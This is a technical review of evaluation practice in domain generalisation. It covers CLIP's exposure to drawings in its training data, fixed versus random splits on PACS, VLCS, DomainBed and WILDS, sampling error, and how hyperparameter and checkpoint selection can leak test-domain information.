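CLIP loses more than half its accuracy on drawings and paintings, but none on photographs, when its training data contains no renditions. The proportional loss was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million. Mayilvahanan and colleagues take this as a sign that the loss would persist at larger scales, which is plausible, but they did not test it. The models they did test are also weak by current standards.

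The random sample contains both ambiguous images and renditions, so on its own it couldn't show which of the two made the difference. The mixtures show that it was the renditions, since they contain renditions but no images classed as ambiguous, and models trained on them do just as well. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not control the choice of objects. If web pages show some classes mostly as drawings, filtering out the drawings also removes most examples of those classes, and part of the 22-point loss would come from unfamiliar objects instead of an unfamiliar style.

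A score of 17.8% on test sets with hundreds of classes is still far above chance, so CLIP does learn something about drawings from photographs, though inefficiently. Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions raised accuracy on renditions by 23 points and lowered it on natural images by less than a point. Replacing another three million raised accuracy on renditions by only 1.3 points more. Models trained on more photographs also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on drawings. The paper's main text recommends between one and three natural images per rendition, but a figure caption reverses the ratio.

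These results are consistent with *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, where CLIP generalised well to sketches or clip art left out of its training data if it had trained on a variety of other styles, but did much worse if it had trained on natural images alone. LAION-Natural matches the second case because it excludes all drawn and painted styles. PACS is closer to the first, since a model tested on sketches still trains on paintings and cartoons.

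### Making CLIP forget

Training CLIP from scratch takes a lot of compute (Mayilvahanan and colleagues used about 8,000 GPU hours for 28 fairly small models). In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried two approaches that need less.

The first was to choose test data further from what a model has trained on. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, tested it on 33 datasets, and measured each dataset's distance from ImageNet as the average of two scores, one for how unusual the images look and one for how far the class names fall outside ImageNet's. The greater the distance, the less fine-tuning helped, with a correlation of −0.76. Most of this came from the class names, whose score alone had a correlation of −0.61, against −0.10 for the image score.

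The distances don't measure difficulty. The four Terra Incognita cameras score between 51 and 52, slightly closer to ImageNet than the PACS photos at 55. Yet the CLIP model in this study, the smaller ViT-B/32, gets 99.5% zero-shot on those photos and 4.7% on camera L100. (Only the averaged distances are safe to use for single datasets, since the columns for the two component scores appear to be swapped in one of the published tables.)

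Their second approach was to make CLIP forget. They attached a small classifier to the image encoder and trained it to tell DomainNet images from random noise, while training the encoder to make the two indistinguishable. At the same time, they trained the encoder on 595,000 ordinary captioned images to preserve its general abilities. Zero-shot accuracy on DomainNet fell from 64.3% to 53.0% for clipart, from 57.9% to 45.5% for sketches, and from 12.1% to 0.3% for quickdraw. Average accuracy on the 33 other datasets fell from 51.1% to 45.5%.

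The table gives results on some of those other datasets before and after forgetting. The last two columns are for models that Son and colleagues then fine-tuned on ImageNet in the ordinary way.

| Test data | Zero-shot, before | Zero-shot, after | Fine-tuned, before | Fine-tuned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, photo | 99.5 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 99.5 |
| PACS, art painting | 95.2 | 93.8 | 91.4 | 87.0 |
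| PACS, cartoon | 96.7 | 94.6 | 87.4 | 82.8 |
| PACS, sketch | 83.3 | 30.0 | 75.9 | 71.1 |
| Office-Home, clipart | 61.4 | 50.7 | 56.8 | 53.7 |
| Office-Home, real | 86.7 | 80.4 | 80.3 | 76.9 |
| Stanford Cars (photos) | 52.2 | 30.6 | 20.0 | 11.1 |

The collapse on PACS sketches is probably related to the one on quickdraw, since both sets of images consist of thin lines on a plain background. Fine-tuning on ImageNet, which contains hardly any drawings, brings accuracy on the sketches back up from 30.0% to 71.1%. A network that had never seen a sketch would be unlikely to learn that much about them from photographs. It seems more likely that the procedure disrupted the link between sketches and class names without erasing the network's knowledge of sketches, and that fine-tuning repaired the link.

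The forgetting also wasn't selective. Performance on photographs of cars fell by 22 points, about twice as much as on DomainNet's own clipart, so it is hard to tell how much of any later drop comes from a missing style and how much from general damage to the model.

Son and colleagues used the damaged network to test their own method, CLIP-DCA, which trains one part of the network to recognise styles and another to ignore them. From that network, CLIP-DCA averages 52.1% over the 33 datasets, compared with 49.0% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same real images. It also trains on 4,096 computer-generated pictures in 512 styles, including charcoal sketches, line drawings and cartoons. These pictures have no class labels, but they expose the network to some of the styles it was supposed to have forgotten, so CLIP-DCA's 79.7% on PACS sketches is not a result on an unseen style.

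### Duplicates, familiar styles and familiar classes

"The model has seen the test data" can mean that it has seen the same images, other images in the same style, or the same classes in that style. A remedy for one may not help with the others.

Duplicate images are the easiest to deal with, because researchers can search for and delete them. Ramos and colleagues compared embeddings across seven widely used image datasets, none of them a domain generalisation benchmark. Identical images usually made up less than 3% of a test set, and near-identical ones up to 7%. These counts are conservative, since the thresholds missed most copies that had been cropped, rotated or recoloured. They also cite the developers' own checks, which found up to 21.5% overlap between CLIP's training data and its test sets, and 1% to 5% for OpenCLIP.

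Duplicates can explain only a small part of CLIP's success, however. If a share $d$ of the test images are duplicates, and a model that would otherwise have accuracy $a$ gets all of them right, its score rises by

$$d\,(1 - a)$$

With $d = 5\%$ and $a = 75\%$, that is 1.25 points. On PACS, where $a$ is already above 95%, it would be at most about a quarter of a point. An earlier study led by Mayilvahanan removed images very similar to the test sets from CLIP's training data and found that CLIP still generalised well. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* reports that at least 6.4% of the remaining 187 million images were still renditions, which makes that result less reassuring.

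Deleting copies or collecting new test images therefore doesn't make a style new to the model. A newly drawn set of sketches would contain no duplicates, but CLIP would still have trained on other sketches. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) found the same problem in models that forecast time series. Even on data recorded after the models' training, the largest advantage was in the domain that made up most of one model's pretraining data. The paper recommends holding out whole domains, which is possible only if developers disclose what they trained on. For images, that means either pretraining without the style, as with LAION-Natural, or testing on kinds of images that are rare on the web.

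A model can also fail on a familiar style if it hasn't seen the test classes in that style. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* tested models that had seen sketches of some classes, for example, but not of the test classes. These models sometimes did worse than models that had seen no sketches at all, possibly because they had learned to associate the sketch style with the classes they had seen in it. PACS can't reveal this failure in CLIP, because web pages contain sketches of all its classes. A benchmark that could reveal it would need control over the pretraining data, which might include photographs of horses and sketches of dogs but leave sketches of horses for the test.

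## Fixed and random data splits

Leaving one domain out determines where the test images come from, but experimenters must still decide how much of each training domain to keep for validation and how much of the held-out domain to test on. Papers have made these choices differently for the same dataset and still reported their results under its name.

### Who tests on which images

Li and colleagues split PACS and VLCS differently in the same paper. For PACS, they used 90% of each training domain for training and 10% for validation, published this split with the dataset, and tested on the whole held-out domain. For VLCS, they followed a 2015 paper by Ghifary and colleagues. Kang and Nandakumar describe that paper's protocol as randomly splitting each domain into 70% for training and 30% for testing.

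Later papers on VLCS apply the 70/30 rule in different ways. *Rethinking Domain Generalization Baselines* tests on a predefined 30%, drawn at random once and kept the same since. It splits the other 70% at random into training and validation images, 9 to 1, so it trains on 63% of each training domain. Matsuura and Harada (2020), in *Domain Generalization Using a Mixture of Multiple Latent Domains*, hold out 30% of the training domains for validation and test on every image of the held-out domain. Both papers cite the same earlier work, on a method called JiGen, as the model for their experiments, so a reader can't tell from the citation alone which images they tested on.

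For Office-Home, *Rethinking Domain Generalization Baselines* uses a new random 90/10 split of the training domains for each of its three runs. In *Domain Generalization Guided by Gradient Signal to Noise Ratio of Parameters*, Michalkiewicz, Faraki and colleagues (2023) train on every image of the training domains, which leaves none for validation, and call this standard practice.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz replaced all of these rules with one. DomainBed pools any official training, validation and test sets in a dataset, then splits each domain 80/20 at random. It draws new splits for each of its three repetitions.

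| Dataset and paper | Training domains: training / validation | Part of the test domain used for the score | Fixed or random |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, Li and colleagues | 90% / 10% | all | fixed, published |
| VLCS, Ghifary's protocol | 70%, including any validation images | 30% | random |
| VLCS, *Rethinking Domain Generalization Baselines* | 63% / 7% | 30% | test part fixed, the rest random |
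| VLCS, Matsuura and Harada | 70% / 30% | all | not stated |
| Office-Home, *Rethinking Domain Generalization Baselines* | 90% / 10% | all | random, new for each run |
| Office-Home, Michalkiewicz and colleagues | 100% / none | all | no split |
| Every dataset, DomainBed | 80% / 20% | 80% | random, new for each repetition |

In both the DomainBed paper and its code, the final score comes from 80% of the test domain. The other 20% is reserved for oracle selection, so those labelled images go unused when an experimenter chooses hyperparameters without test-domain data.

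The conventions also change the amount of training data. With Caltech101 as the test domain, the other three VLCS domains contain 9,314 images. The predefined split uses about 5,870 of them for training, and DomainBed uses about 7,450, or 27% more.

### How much the choice of test images matters

Suppose a model classifies a share $p$ of some kind of image correctly. If the test set consists of $n$ independent draws, the measured accuracy has a standard error of

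$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Caltech101 is the smallest domain in VLCS, with 1,415 images, and models usually get about 97% of them right. The table gives the standard error for the three ways of testing. It adds LabelMe, where accuracy is much lower, and the average over all four VLCS domains. (For the domains other than Caltech101, the calculation uses ERM's accuracies from the first version of the DomainBed paper.)

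| Part of the test domain | Caltech101 images | Expected errors | SE, Caltech101 | SE, LabelMe | SE, VLCS average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 424 | 13 | 0.83 | 1.71 | 0.68 |
| 80% | 1,132 | 34 | 0.51 | 1.05 | 0.42 |
| all | 1,415 | 42 | 0.45 | 0.94 | 0.37 |

With 424 test images, one more mistake lowers accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point. LabelMe has nearly twice as many images, but its scores are less certain because accuracies near 60% vary more from sample to sample than accuracies near 100%.

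These figures are calculated as if the dataset were a sample from a larger supply of similar photos. Someone comparing two papers may only want to know how far a score on part of a domain tends to differ from the same model's score on all of it. If the part is a random fraction $f$ of the domain, the standard error is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-f}$. On Caltech101 that gives about 0.7 points for the 30% test and 0.2 for the 80% test. Testing on the whole domain removes this error.

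Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list the best published VLCS averages from before DomainBed. Eight consecutive methods fall between 72.11 and 74.11, an average step of about 0.3 points, which is less than half the standard error of a single VLCS average on 30% of the images. The list also mixes test conventions. It includes both JiGen's 73.19 and Matsuura and Harada's 73.88, although Matsuura and Harada report testing on the whole domain and *Rethinking Domain Generalization Baselines* attributes the 30% test to JiGen.

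Recent gains can be just as small. Using DomainBed's protocol with three random seeds, Chen and Seghouane report an average of 69.5 over PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita for their method with a ResNet-50, and 69.4 for the best competing method. They concede that some of their improvements are modest. Each of these averages would have a standard error of roughly 0.2 points even if the methods were tested on every image in all four datasets. The difference between two methods can be estimated more precisely than either score, but only if both methods classify the same images.

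### Two results called "VLCS accuracy"

The table shows four sets of VLCS results. The two ERM columns come from separate papers, both using AlexNet. The other two columns are for MMLD, Matsuura and Harada's method, which groups the training images by style and trains the network to make the groups hard to tell apart. One MMLD column gives the published scores, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list them, and the other gives the scores that *Rethinking Domain Generalization Baselines* reports from running Matsuura and Harada's code on the predefined split.

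| Test domain | ERM, Li and colleagues | ERM, *Rethinking Domain Generalization Baselines* | MMLD, published | MMLD, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 93.4 | 94.9 | 96.7 | 96.9 |
| LabelMe | 62.1 | 59.1 | 58.8 | 59.1 |
| SUN09 | 64.2 | 64.6 | 68.1 | 62.1 |
| VOC2007 | 68.4 | 71.3 | 72.0 | 68.5 |
| Average | 72.0 | 72.5 | 73.9 | 71.6 |

In the paper that tested both methods on the same images, MMLD scores almost one point below ERM. Comparing MMLD's published average with the ERM result from Li and colleagues instead puts MMLD almost two points ahead.

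The split explains some of these differences better than others. The two ERM averages are close, but the LabelMe scores differ by three points in one direction and the VOC2007 scores by three in the other. If each paper used its own random 30%, the LabelMe scores would typically differ by about two points by chance, even for an identical model, so a difference of three is unremarkable.

The choice of test images is unlikely to explain MMLD's six-point drop on SUN09. The score on a random 30% of SUN09 should differ from the score on the whole domain with a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the drop is nearly five standard errors. The amount of training data can't easily explain it either, since the two protocols train on 70% and 63% of each domain. Something else in the training or the code must have differed. It's worth doing this calculation before attributing a difference between two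 VLCS scores to the splits.

### What fixed and random splits are each good for

A fixed split allows a paired comparison. Let $a$ be the share of test images that only method A gets right, and $b$ the share that only method B gets right. A's lead is $a - b$, and its standard error is

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\frac{a + b - (a-b)^2}{n}}$$

Images that both methods get right, or both get wrong, contribute nothing to the lead. Suppose A scores 97% on Caltech101 and B 96%, with only A right on $a = 2\%$ of images and only B right on $b = 1\%$. If both are tested on the same 424 images, A's one-point lead has a standard error of 0.84 points. If each were tested on its own independent sample of 424 images, the standard error would be 1.26. If both are tested on all 1,415 images, it falls to 0.46. The lead is then about twice its standard error, which is some evidence that it is real.

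To use this formula, a researcher needs to know which images each method got right, but papers normally publish only the totals. A fixed split at least lets researchers recover that information by rerunning the code. It also lets anyone repeat an experiment on exactly the same images.

With a fixed split, every study has the same sampling error. If the predefined 30% of LabelMe happens to contain unusually many confusing street scenes, every score on it will be too low. Researchers can also gradually fit their methods to a fixed test set.

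Repeating an experiment with different random splits shows how much the results depend on the split, but DomainBed redraws the initial weights and hyperparameters at the same time, so the spread between its repetitions doesn't isolate that effect. The repetitions also share most of their test images, since any two random 80% parts of Caltech101 have 80% of their images in common. Three repetitions together test all but about 11 of the 1,415 images, so averaging them can't bring the sampling error much below the 0.45 points for the whole domain. In the first DomainBed results, CORAL scores 98.8 ± 0.1 on Caltech101, but the sampling error at that accuracy is about 0.3 even when every image is tested.

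The overlap also means that random splits barely protect against researchers collectively fitting their methods to the test images. A new draw from the same 1,415 photos still consists mostly of photos that researchers have already tested on.

Comparisons within one DomainBed study are paired, because all methods use the same splits in a given repetition. Comparisons between papers are paired only if their splits match, which using the same seeds doesn't guarantee. DomainBed shuffles a list of image positions with a seed computed from the repetition number and the domain's place in alphabetical order. If one copy of a dataset lacks a single file, the same seed can produce a very different split. Renaming a domain can also change the split, because it can change the alphabetical order. DomainBed calls the last two VLCS domains SUN09 and VOC2007, while *Rethinking Domain Generalization Baselines*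 calls them SUN and Pascal. Folders with the second pair of names would swap places and exchange seeds. This is a practical concern, because Chen and Seghouane mention inconsistent domain names and image counts in earlier papers. Publishing the file names in each split would remove it.

The PACS rule of testing on the whole held-out domain seems the best of these. It gives the smallest sampling error, and every paper uses the same test images without having to coordinate seeds. Only the split of the training domains is then random, and repeating that split shows how sensitive a method is to its training data. The rule does not suit experiments that need some test-domain images for another purpose, such as oracle selection.

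### Related images on both sides of a split

A split can also fail because the images in its two parts are too closely related. The clearest case is the usual version of Rotated MNIST, which repeats the same 1,000 digits at every angle. A model tested at 30 degrees has already trained on every test digit, correctly labelled, at the other five angles. It can do well by recognising a particular handwritten 7 at a slightly different angle, even if it cannot classify a new one.

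The reuse of digits across domains was probably deliberate. Rotated MNIST and the VLCS protocol both come from a 2015 paper by Ghifary and colleagues. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that the method in that paper assumes each training domain contains the same examples, like photographs of one object from several viewpoints. That assumption is reasonable for the training domains, but it doesn't justify putting the same digits in the test domain.

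In DomainBed's version, each digit appears at only one angle, which removes the leak, but a model also trains on about 46,700 different digits instead of at most 1,000. These two changes should shift accuracy in opposite directions, so scores on the old and new versions aren't comparable. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz still compare ERM's 98.0 on the new version with the 97.2 that DIVA, the best earlier method, scored on the old one, though they list the additional digits among the likely reasons for ERM's strong result.

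The scores at individual angles fit this account. ERM is ahead by 2.1 points at 0 degrees and 3.7 at 75, where a model has to extrapolate and more varied training digits should help. At the four angles in between, DIVA is ahead by 0.1 to 0.3 points, despite having so few training digits. In the old version, each test digit at these angles also appears in training, rotated 15 degrees to either side. The methods also differ, so this is only weak evidence. A cleaner experiment would use one set of digits for all the training angles and new digits for the test angle, and keep the amount of data constant.

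Natural images can have the same problem. DomainBed splits Terra Incognita's frames at random, without keeping the frames of a burst together. If one frame of a three-frame burst lands in the validation part, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the others is in the training part ($1 - 0.2^2$). The validation images are then near-copies of training images, and accuracy on them will overestimate accuracy on new images, even from the same camera. Beery and colleagues avoided this by dividing the images into even and odd days. Bursts also reduce the effective size of the test set. If a model always got all three frames of a burst right or all three wrong, the true standard error would be about 1.7 times the value from the formula ($\sqrt{3}$).

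PACS may contain a milder version of the Rotated MNIST leak. Its photo and sketch domains both include images from Sketchy, a dataset in which contributors drew each sketch from a particular photograph. Some test sketches could therefore show the same horse, in the same pose, as a training photo. Matching the file names would show how often this happens.

### Separate validation domains in WILDS

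WILDS, a suite of datasets from practical applications, provides an official split for each dataset. Its software loads this split, so papers that follow the rules use the same test data. In the datasets that test generalisation to new domains, the out-of-distribution validation set comes from domains that appear in neither training nor testing. Many of the datasets also have a second validation set, drawn from the training domains, for measuring in-distribution accuracy.

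Camelyon17, the tissue dataset, contains images from five hospitals. Three supply the training images, one the validation images and one the test images. The WILDS camera-trap dataset, iWildCam, uses 243 cameras for training, 32 for validation and 48 for testing. Its in-distribution validation and test images come from the training cameras but from different days, which keeps each burst of photos on one side of the split.

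This design removes the confusion over which images a paper tested on, and large test sets make the ordinary sampling error very small. Camelyon17's test hospital supplies about 85,000 image patches, so at 70% accuracy the formula gives a standard error of 0.16 points. (The true figure is larger, because the patches come from only ten slides.)

A fixed split doesn't make scores stable. In the 2021 WILDS paper, ERM averaged 70.3% at the test hospital, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points between training runs that differed only in their random seeds. All the runs used the same split, so the variation did not come from the split. The same models averaged 93.2% on held-out images from the training hospitals and 84.9% at the validation hospital. A separate validation domain gives some indication that accuracy will fall at a new hospital, but here the drop at the validation hospital was less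 than half the drop at the test hospital.

Fixed roles also have a drawback. PACS and VLCS rotate their test domain, whereas Camelyon17's official score is always measured on the same hospital. If that hospital's staining is unusual, a method that happens to suit it will score higher than it would elsewhere, and researchers can't detect this by repeating runs. The test labels are also public, so researchers can fit their methods to that hospital over time, just as they can to Office-Home's clipart. iWildCam is less vulnerable because its result covers 48 unseen cameras instead of a single test domain.

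## How hyperparameters are chosen and when the choice uses test data

Experimenters choose hyperparameters using validation images set aside from the data, but no set of images is ideal for this. Results on images from the training domains may poorly predict performance on the test domain, and if experimenters use images from the test domain, that domain is no longer unseen.

### Why the choice is hard

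In ordinary supervised learning, validation and test images come from the same distribution, so a setting that does well on one usually does well on the other. In domain generalisation, the test images come from a different distribution, so this may not hold. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that no rule based only on the training domains is guaranteed to pick the most accurate model for every possible test domain. Suppose one model labels an image "horse" and another labels it "dog". One test domain could consist of just that image with the label "horse", and another of the same image with the label "dog". The training data are identical in both cases, so a rule that picks the right model for one domain picks the wrong model for the other. Real test domains are less arbitrary than this, but any rule still depends on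 an assumption about how they relate to the training domains.

The settings can also change what a method does. IRM adds a penalty to the training loss, and DomainBed's random search draws the penalty's weight from a range of 0.1 to 100,000 and the step at which it takes full effect from a range of 1 to 10,000. In about one draw in thirteen, that step falls after the end of a 5,000-step run. Shahtalebi, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2021), in *SAND-mask*, point out that there is no well-founded way to set this step without a representative test set. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz add that most of the methods they tested behave like ERM under some settings, so the selection rule also determines how far a method departs from ERM.

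### Three ways to select

For each method and test domain, such as sketch in PACS, DomainBed draws 20 random hyperparameter configurations. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare three ways of choosing among them.

In the earlier PACS example, training-domain validation keeps the model with the highest accuracy on held-out photos, paintings and cartoons. This method assumes that training and test images follow similar distributions.

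With photos, paintings and cartoons as the training domains, leave-one-domain-out validation requires three extra models per configuration. The experimenter trains each model on two of the domains and tests it on the third, then picks the configuration with the best average score and retrains it on all three. The assumption is that training and test domains are drawn from one population of domains, and that the goal is good average performance over that population. Testing on an unseen domain is closer to the real task, but the average rests on only three domains, and each extra model learns from only two.

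Oracle selection keeps the model with the highest accuracy on a held-out part of the sketches. It needs no assumption about how the domains are related, but it uses labels that a domain generalisation method is not supposed to have. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say it is not a valid way to benchmark, and report it to show how much selection could improve. They train every model for the same number of steps and evaluate only the last checkpoint (the saved state of the network), which limits each search to 20 evaluations on test data. They tried limiting the number of labelled test images instead, but the results varied too much.

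The oracle can do worse than training-domain validation because only training-domain validation may pick an earlier checkpoint. For example, IRM scores 33.9 on DomainNet with training-domain validation and 28.0 with the oracle.

Each of DomainBed's three repetitions includes a new hyperparameter search, so the error bars include variation from the search. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that every method come with its own selection rule and that researchers label oracle results as such.

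### Colored MNIST, where selection decides the winner

The table gives average accuracies on Colored MNIST from the first version (2020) and the conference version (2021) of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's DomainBed paper.

| Selection method | ERM, first version | IRM, first version | ERM, conference version | IRM, conference version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain | 52.0 | 51.8 | 51.5 | 52.0 |
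| Leave-one-domain-out | 34.2 | 36.3 | 36.7 | 40.3 |
| Oracle | 58.5 | 70.2 | 57.8 | 67.7 |

IRM and ERM are tied with training-domain validation, but with the oracle IRM leads by 11.7 points in the first version and 9.9 in the conference version. In the first version, this lead is large enough to reverse their order over all seven datasets, where IRM is a point behind ERM with training-domain validation and 0.3 points ahead with the oracle.

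The conference version also gives the scores for each test domain.

| Test domain | Training-domain, ERM / IRM | Leave-one-domain-out, ERM / IRM | Oracle, ERM / IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| +90% | 71.7 / 72.5 | 50.0 / 46.7 | 71.8 / 72.0 |
| +80% | 72.9 / 73.3 | 50.1 / 51.2 | 72.9 / 72.5 |
| −90% | 10.0 / 10.2 | 10.0 / 23.1 | 28.7 / 58.5 |

Most of this follows from how often colour and shape match the label. Colour matches it for 90%, 80% and 10% of the digits in the three domains, while shape matches it for 75% in every domain. When −90% is the test domain, a classifier that uses only colour gets 85% on the validation images from the two training domains, and one that uses only shape gets 75%. Training-domain validation therefore selects the colour classifier, which gets 10% on the test domain, almost exactly what both methods score.

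Leave-one-domain-out validation also favours networks that use colour, because the colour rule carries over from +90% to +80%. But when +90% or +80% is the test domain, the training domains have opposite colour rules, and each of the extra models is trained on only one of them. A network that has learned its colour rule well gets only 10% or 20% accuracy on the other domain, whereas one that has learned nothing gets about 50%. Validation then favours networks that have learned nothing, which would explain ERM's 50.0 and 50.1.

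IRM's whole lead under the oracle comes from the −90% domain, where its 58.5% accuracy is not far above guessing. One explanation is that some IRM settings do reduce the reliance on colour, and training-domain validation can't find them. But DomainBed also tunes more hyperparameters for IRM than for ERM. On this dataset, it searches only the learning rate and batch size for ERM, while for IRM it also searches the penalty weight and the step at which the penalty switches on.

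### The effect on the other datasets

Colored MNIST is an extreme case. The table shows ERM's scores on all seven datasets in the conference version.

| Dataset | Training-domain | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.5 | 36.7 | 57.8 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 97.7 | 97.8 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 77.2 | 77.6 |
| PACS | 85.5 | 83.0 | 86.7 |
| Office-Home | 66.5 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
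| Terra Incognita | 46.1 | 41.4 | 53.0 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Average | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 |

Oracle selection raises ERM's average by 2.1 points (the paper's text gives 2.3), and about nine tenths of that gain comes from Colored MNIST and Terra Incognita. It barely helps on VLCS, Office-Home and DomainNet. Leave-one-domain-out validation lowers ERM's average by 3.4 points, but by only 1.5 if Colored MNIST is excluded, so the case against it is weaker than it appears from the overall averages.

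On Terra Incognita, oracle selection raises ERM's accuracy from 42.1% to 49.3% at camera L38 and from 49.8% to 59.4% at L100. ERM then beats always answering "opossum" or always answering "raccoon", which it failed to do with training-domain validation. Poor selection was therefore part of the reason for its low accuracy. The selection may have been poor partly because the validation set contains near-copies of training frames, and a network can score well on these by memorising.

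The selection method can also change how algorithms rank on PACS. With training-domain validation, ERM is 1.1 points ahead of GroupDRO and 0.6 ahead of VREx. With oracle selection, ERM is 0.4 points behind GroupDRO and 0.5 behind VREx, while SagNet drops from 0.8 points ahead of ERM to 0.3 behind. These margins are about the size of the error bars, but papers often claim progress based on margins this small.

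The oracle's advantage also grows with the number of configurations tried. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran ERM on PACS with 100 configurations instead of 20, accuracy rose from 86.7% to 88.0% with oracle selection but did not improve with training-domain validation (85.5% to 85.2%). The oracle's lead grew from 1.2 points to 2.8. A paper that tunes on the test domain without reporting how many configurations it tried could therefore gain more than DomainBed's oracle results suggest.

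### How test data gets in unannounced

A paper can report training-domain validation and still have used the test domain earlier, when the search range was chosen. Yu and colleagues point out that researchers may narrow the range to save computing time, and could use test results to do it. Someone who knows which penalty weights work on the −90% domain could search only those weights and still follow the official procedure exactly. Narrowing the range is harmless if the reason comes from the training data, for example if the training loss doesn't fall for some values.

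Choosing a checkpoint can also use test data. Liu and colleagues save 51 checkpoints in each run. Picking the best of these on the test domain for each of 20 configurations would take 1,020 test evaluations instead of 20.

DomainBed also chooses new hyperparameters for each test domain. With training-domain validation, this leaks no test data, because each choice uses only the domains available for training in that case. Yu and colleagues object that choosing separately for each test domain doesn't match the real goal, a model that works in many unseen domains. Separate choices also make undisclosed tuning on the test domain more effective, because the settings can be fitted to sketches in one run and to photos in the next.

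Design decisions can leak test data as much as numerical settings can. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, by Mucsányi and colleagues, uses the original RSC paper as a case study. That paper compared several ways of choosing which features to switch off during training. On PACS with a ResNet-18, the average accuracy on the held-out domains was 79.9 for the baseline, 81.1 for switching off features at random, 82.0 for the most active features and 82.9 for those with the largest gradients. This is a normal ablation study, in which researchers vary one component at a time, but RSC adopted the last option on the basis of test-domain accuracy. RSC's published PACS average with a ResNet-50 was 87.8. In DomainBed it scored 85.2 with training-domain validation and 86.2 with the oracle, so selection might account for about one point of the difference, and the rest must have other causes.

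The selection rule itself can carry information from the test domains. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) distinguishes choosing a configuration from designing the rule that chooses it. Even if a rule uses only training domains each time someone applies it, its designers may have relied on test results from the same benchmark.

Some recent papers openly tune on the test domain. *PEER pressure* (2025) reports tuning hyperparameters on the test data, following earlier work, and then repeats the comparison with two other validation sets, one from the training domain and one made by altering training images. Its method still beats the baselines. A check like this is useful, although it can't undo design decisions that the test data had already influenced.

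### Testing one model on several domains

Yu and colleagues propose testing each trained model on several unseen domains at once. It should be harder to find settings that suit three domains than settings that suit one.

One study divided the six domains of DomainNet into two groups of three, trained on one group and tested on the other, and did the same with NICO++. It then compared training-domain validation with an oracle that chose settings for one, two or three test domains together. The study defines leakage as the difference in accuracy between the two methods, which the table gives in percentage points.

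| Test domains | Settings chosen for one domain | For two | For three |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: quickdraw, real, sketch | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clipart, infographics, paintings | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim light | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

The leakage had to fall. If $a_k(h)$ is the accuracy of setting $h$ on test domain $k$, then for any $K$ domains

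$$\max_h \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k(h) \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max_h a_k(h)$$

because a single setting can't beat the best setting for each domain. The experiment only shows by how much, and that varies from 35% to 79% with three domains. The quickdraw doodles show the compromise at work. Their accuracy is 11.42% with settings chosen for them alone and 10.81% with settings chosen for all three domains, which is below the 11.09% from training-domain validation.

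This oracle also inflates accuracy more than DomainBed's does. Yu and colleagues report the highest test accuracy they find, so some of the gain from leakage is luck. DomainBed selects models on one part of the test domain and reports their accuracy on the other.

Holding out more test domains reduces the gain from tuning on test data but doesn't eliminate it. With three test domains, more than half of the gain remains in three of the four groups. In two of those, it is still 0.5 to 0.7 points, enough to change the order of many methods. This approach also needs more domains than most datasets have. Yu and colleagues kept a single test domain for PACS, VLCS and Office-Home because holding out two of the four domains would leave only two for training.

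### Whether repeated testing contradicts the definition

Mucsányi and colleagues make a more basic objection. Developers are supposed to have no information about the test domain, but measuring accuracy there requires labelled data from it, and they learn something about the domain from the score. If they then improve the method and test again, the domain is no longer unseen. Mucsányi and colleagues therefore call the evaluation of domain generalisation "contradictory" and conclude that researchers can limit how much they spoil a test set but can't avoid spoiling it.

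A single test is not really a contradiction, however, because the score is a fair measurement for the test domain if the developers finished the model before anyone looked at that domain. The problem begins when the score influences later decisions, and it is a matter of degree. Mucsányi and colleagues accept this in practice. They consider repeated use of the test set within one paper much worse than the slower selection of methods across papers, and suggest testing about once per paper, after choosing all settings on the training domains.

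They also recommend replacing benchmarks from time to time. They answer the objection that scores would no longer be comparable with an analogy to clinical trials, which never test two drugs on exactly the same people and use statistical tests to deal with the difference. The analogy is weaker for PACS because a trial can enrol hundreds of patients, while a new version of PACS with four new styles would still be a sample of only four.

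*Moment Alignment* (2025) takes the opposite position. It reports oracle results in its main text, from a search over 5 configurations instead of 20, and argues that this is more realistic than training-domain validation because practitioners are unlikely to deploy a model without checking it on at least a little target-domain data. This reasonably describes careful deployment, but a little data isn't enough to choose between similar models. For a model with about 80% accuracy, an estimate from 100 labelled sketches has a standard error of 4 percentage points. DomainBed's oracle uses a fifth of the test domain, or about 786 sketches. Anyone with that many labelled sketches could also train on them, which would be domain adaptation.

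### How well validation on the training domains works in recent studies

*Abduction—Deduction Entanglement* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2026) plots training-domain error against test-domain error for many checkpoints of its method, CRO, on Colored MNIST. The two errors are nearly equal when +90% or +80% is the test domain, so validation on the training domains works well in those cases. When −90% is the test domain, checkpoints with similar training-domain errors have very different test errors.

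With training-domain validation, CRO still reaches 76.0% on the −90% domain, where the earlier methods got about 10%. The selection rule can't explain this, since it would have selected a colour classifier with 85% validation accuracy if one had been available. Presumably none was, because CRO trains against imagined test domains that are as hard as possible. Many checkpoints have an error of 35% to 42% on the training domains but only 22% to 30% on the test domain. A classifier that used only shape would have an error of about 25% on both, so some of these networks have probably learned the reverse of the training domains' colour rule.

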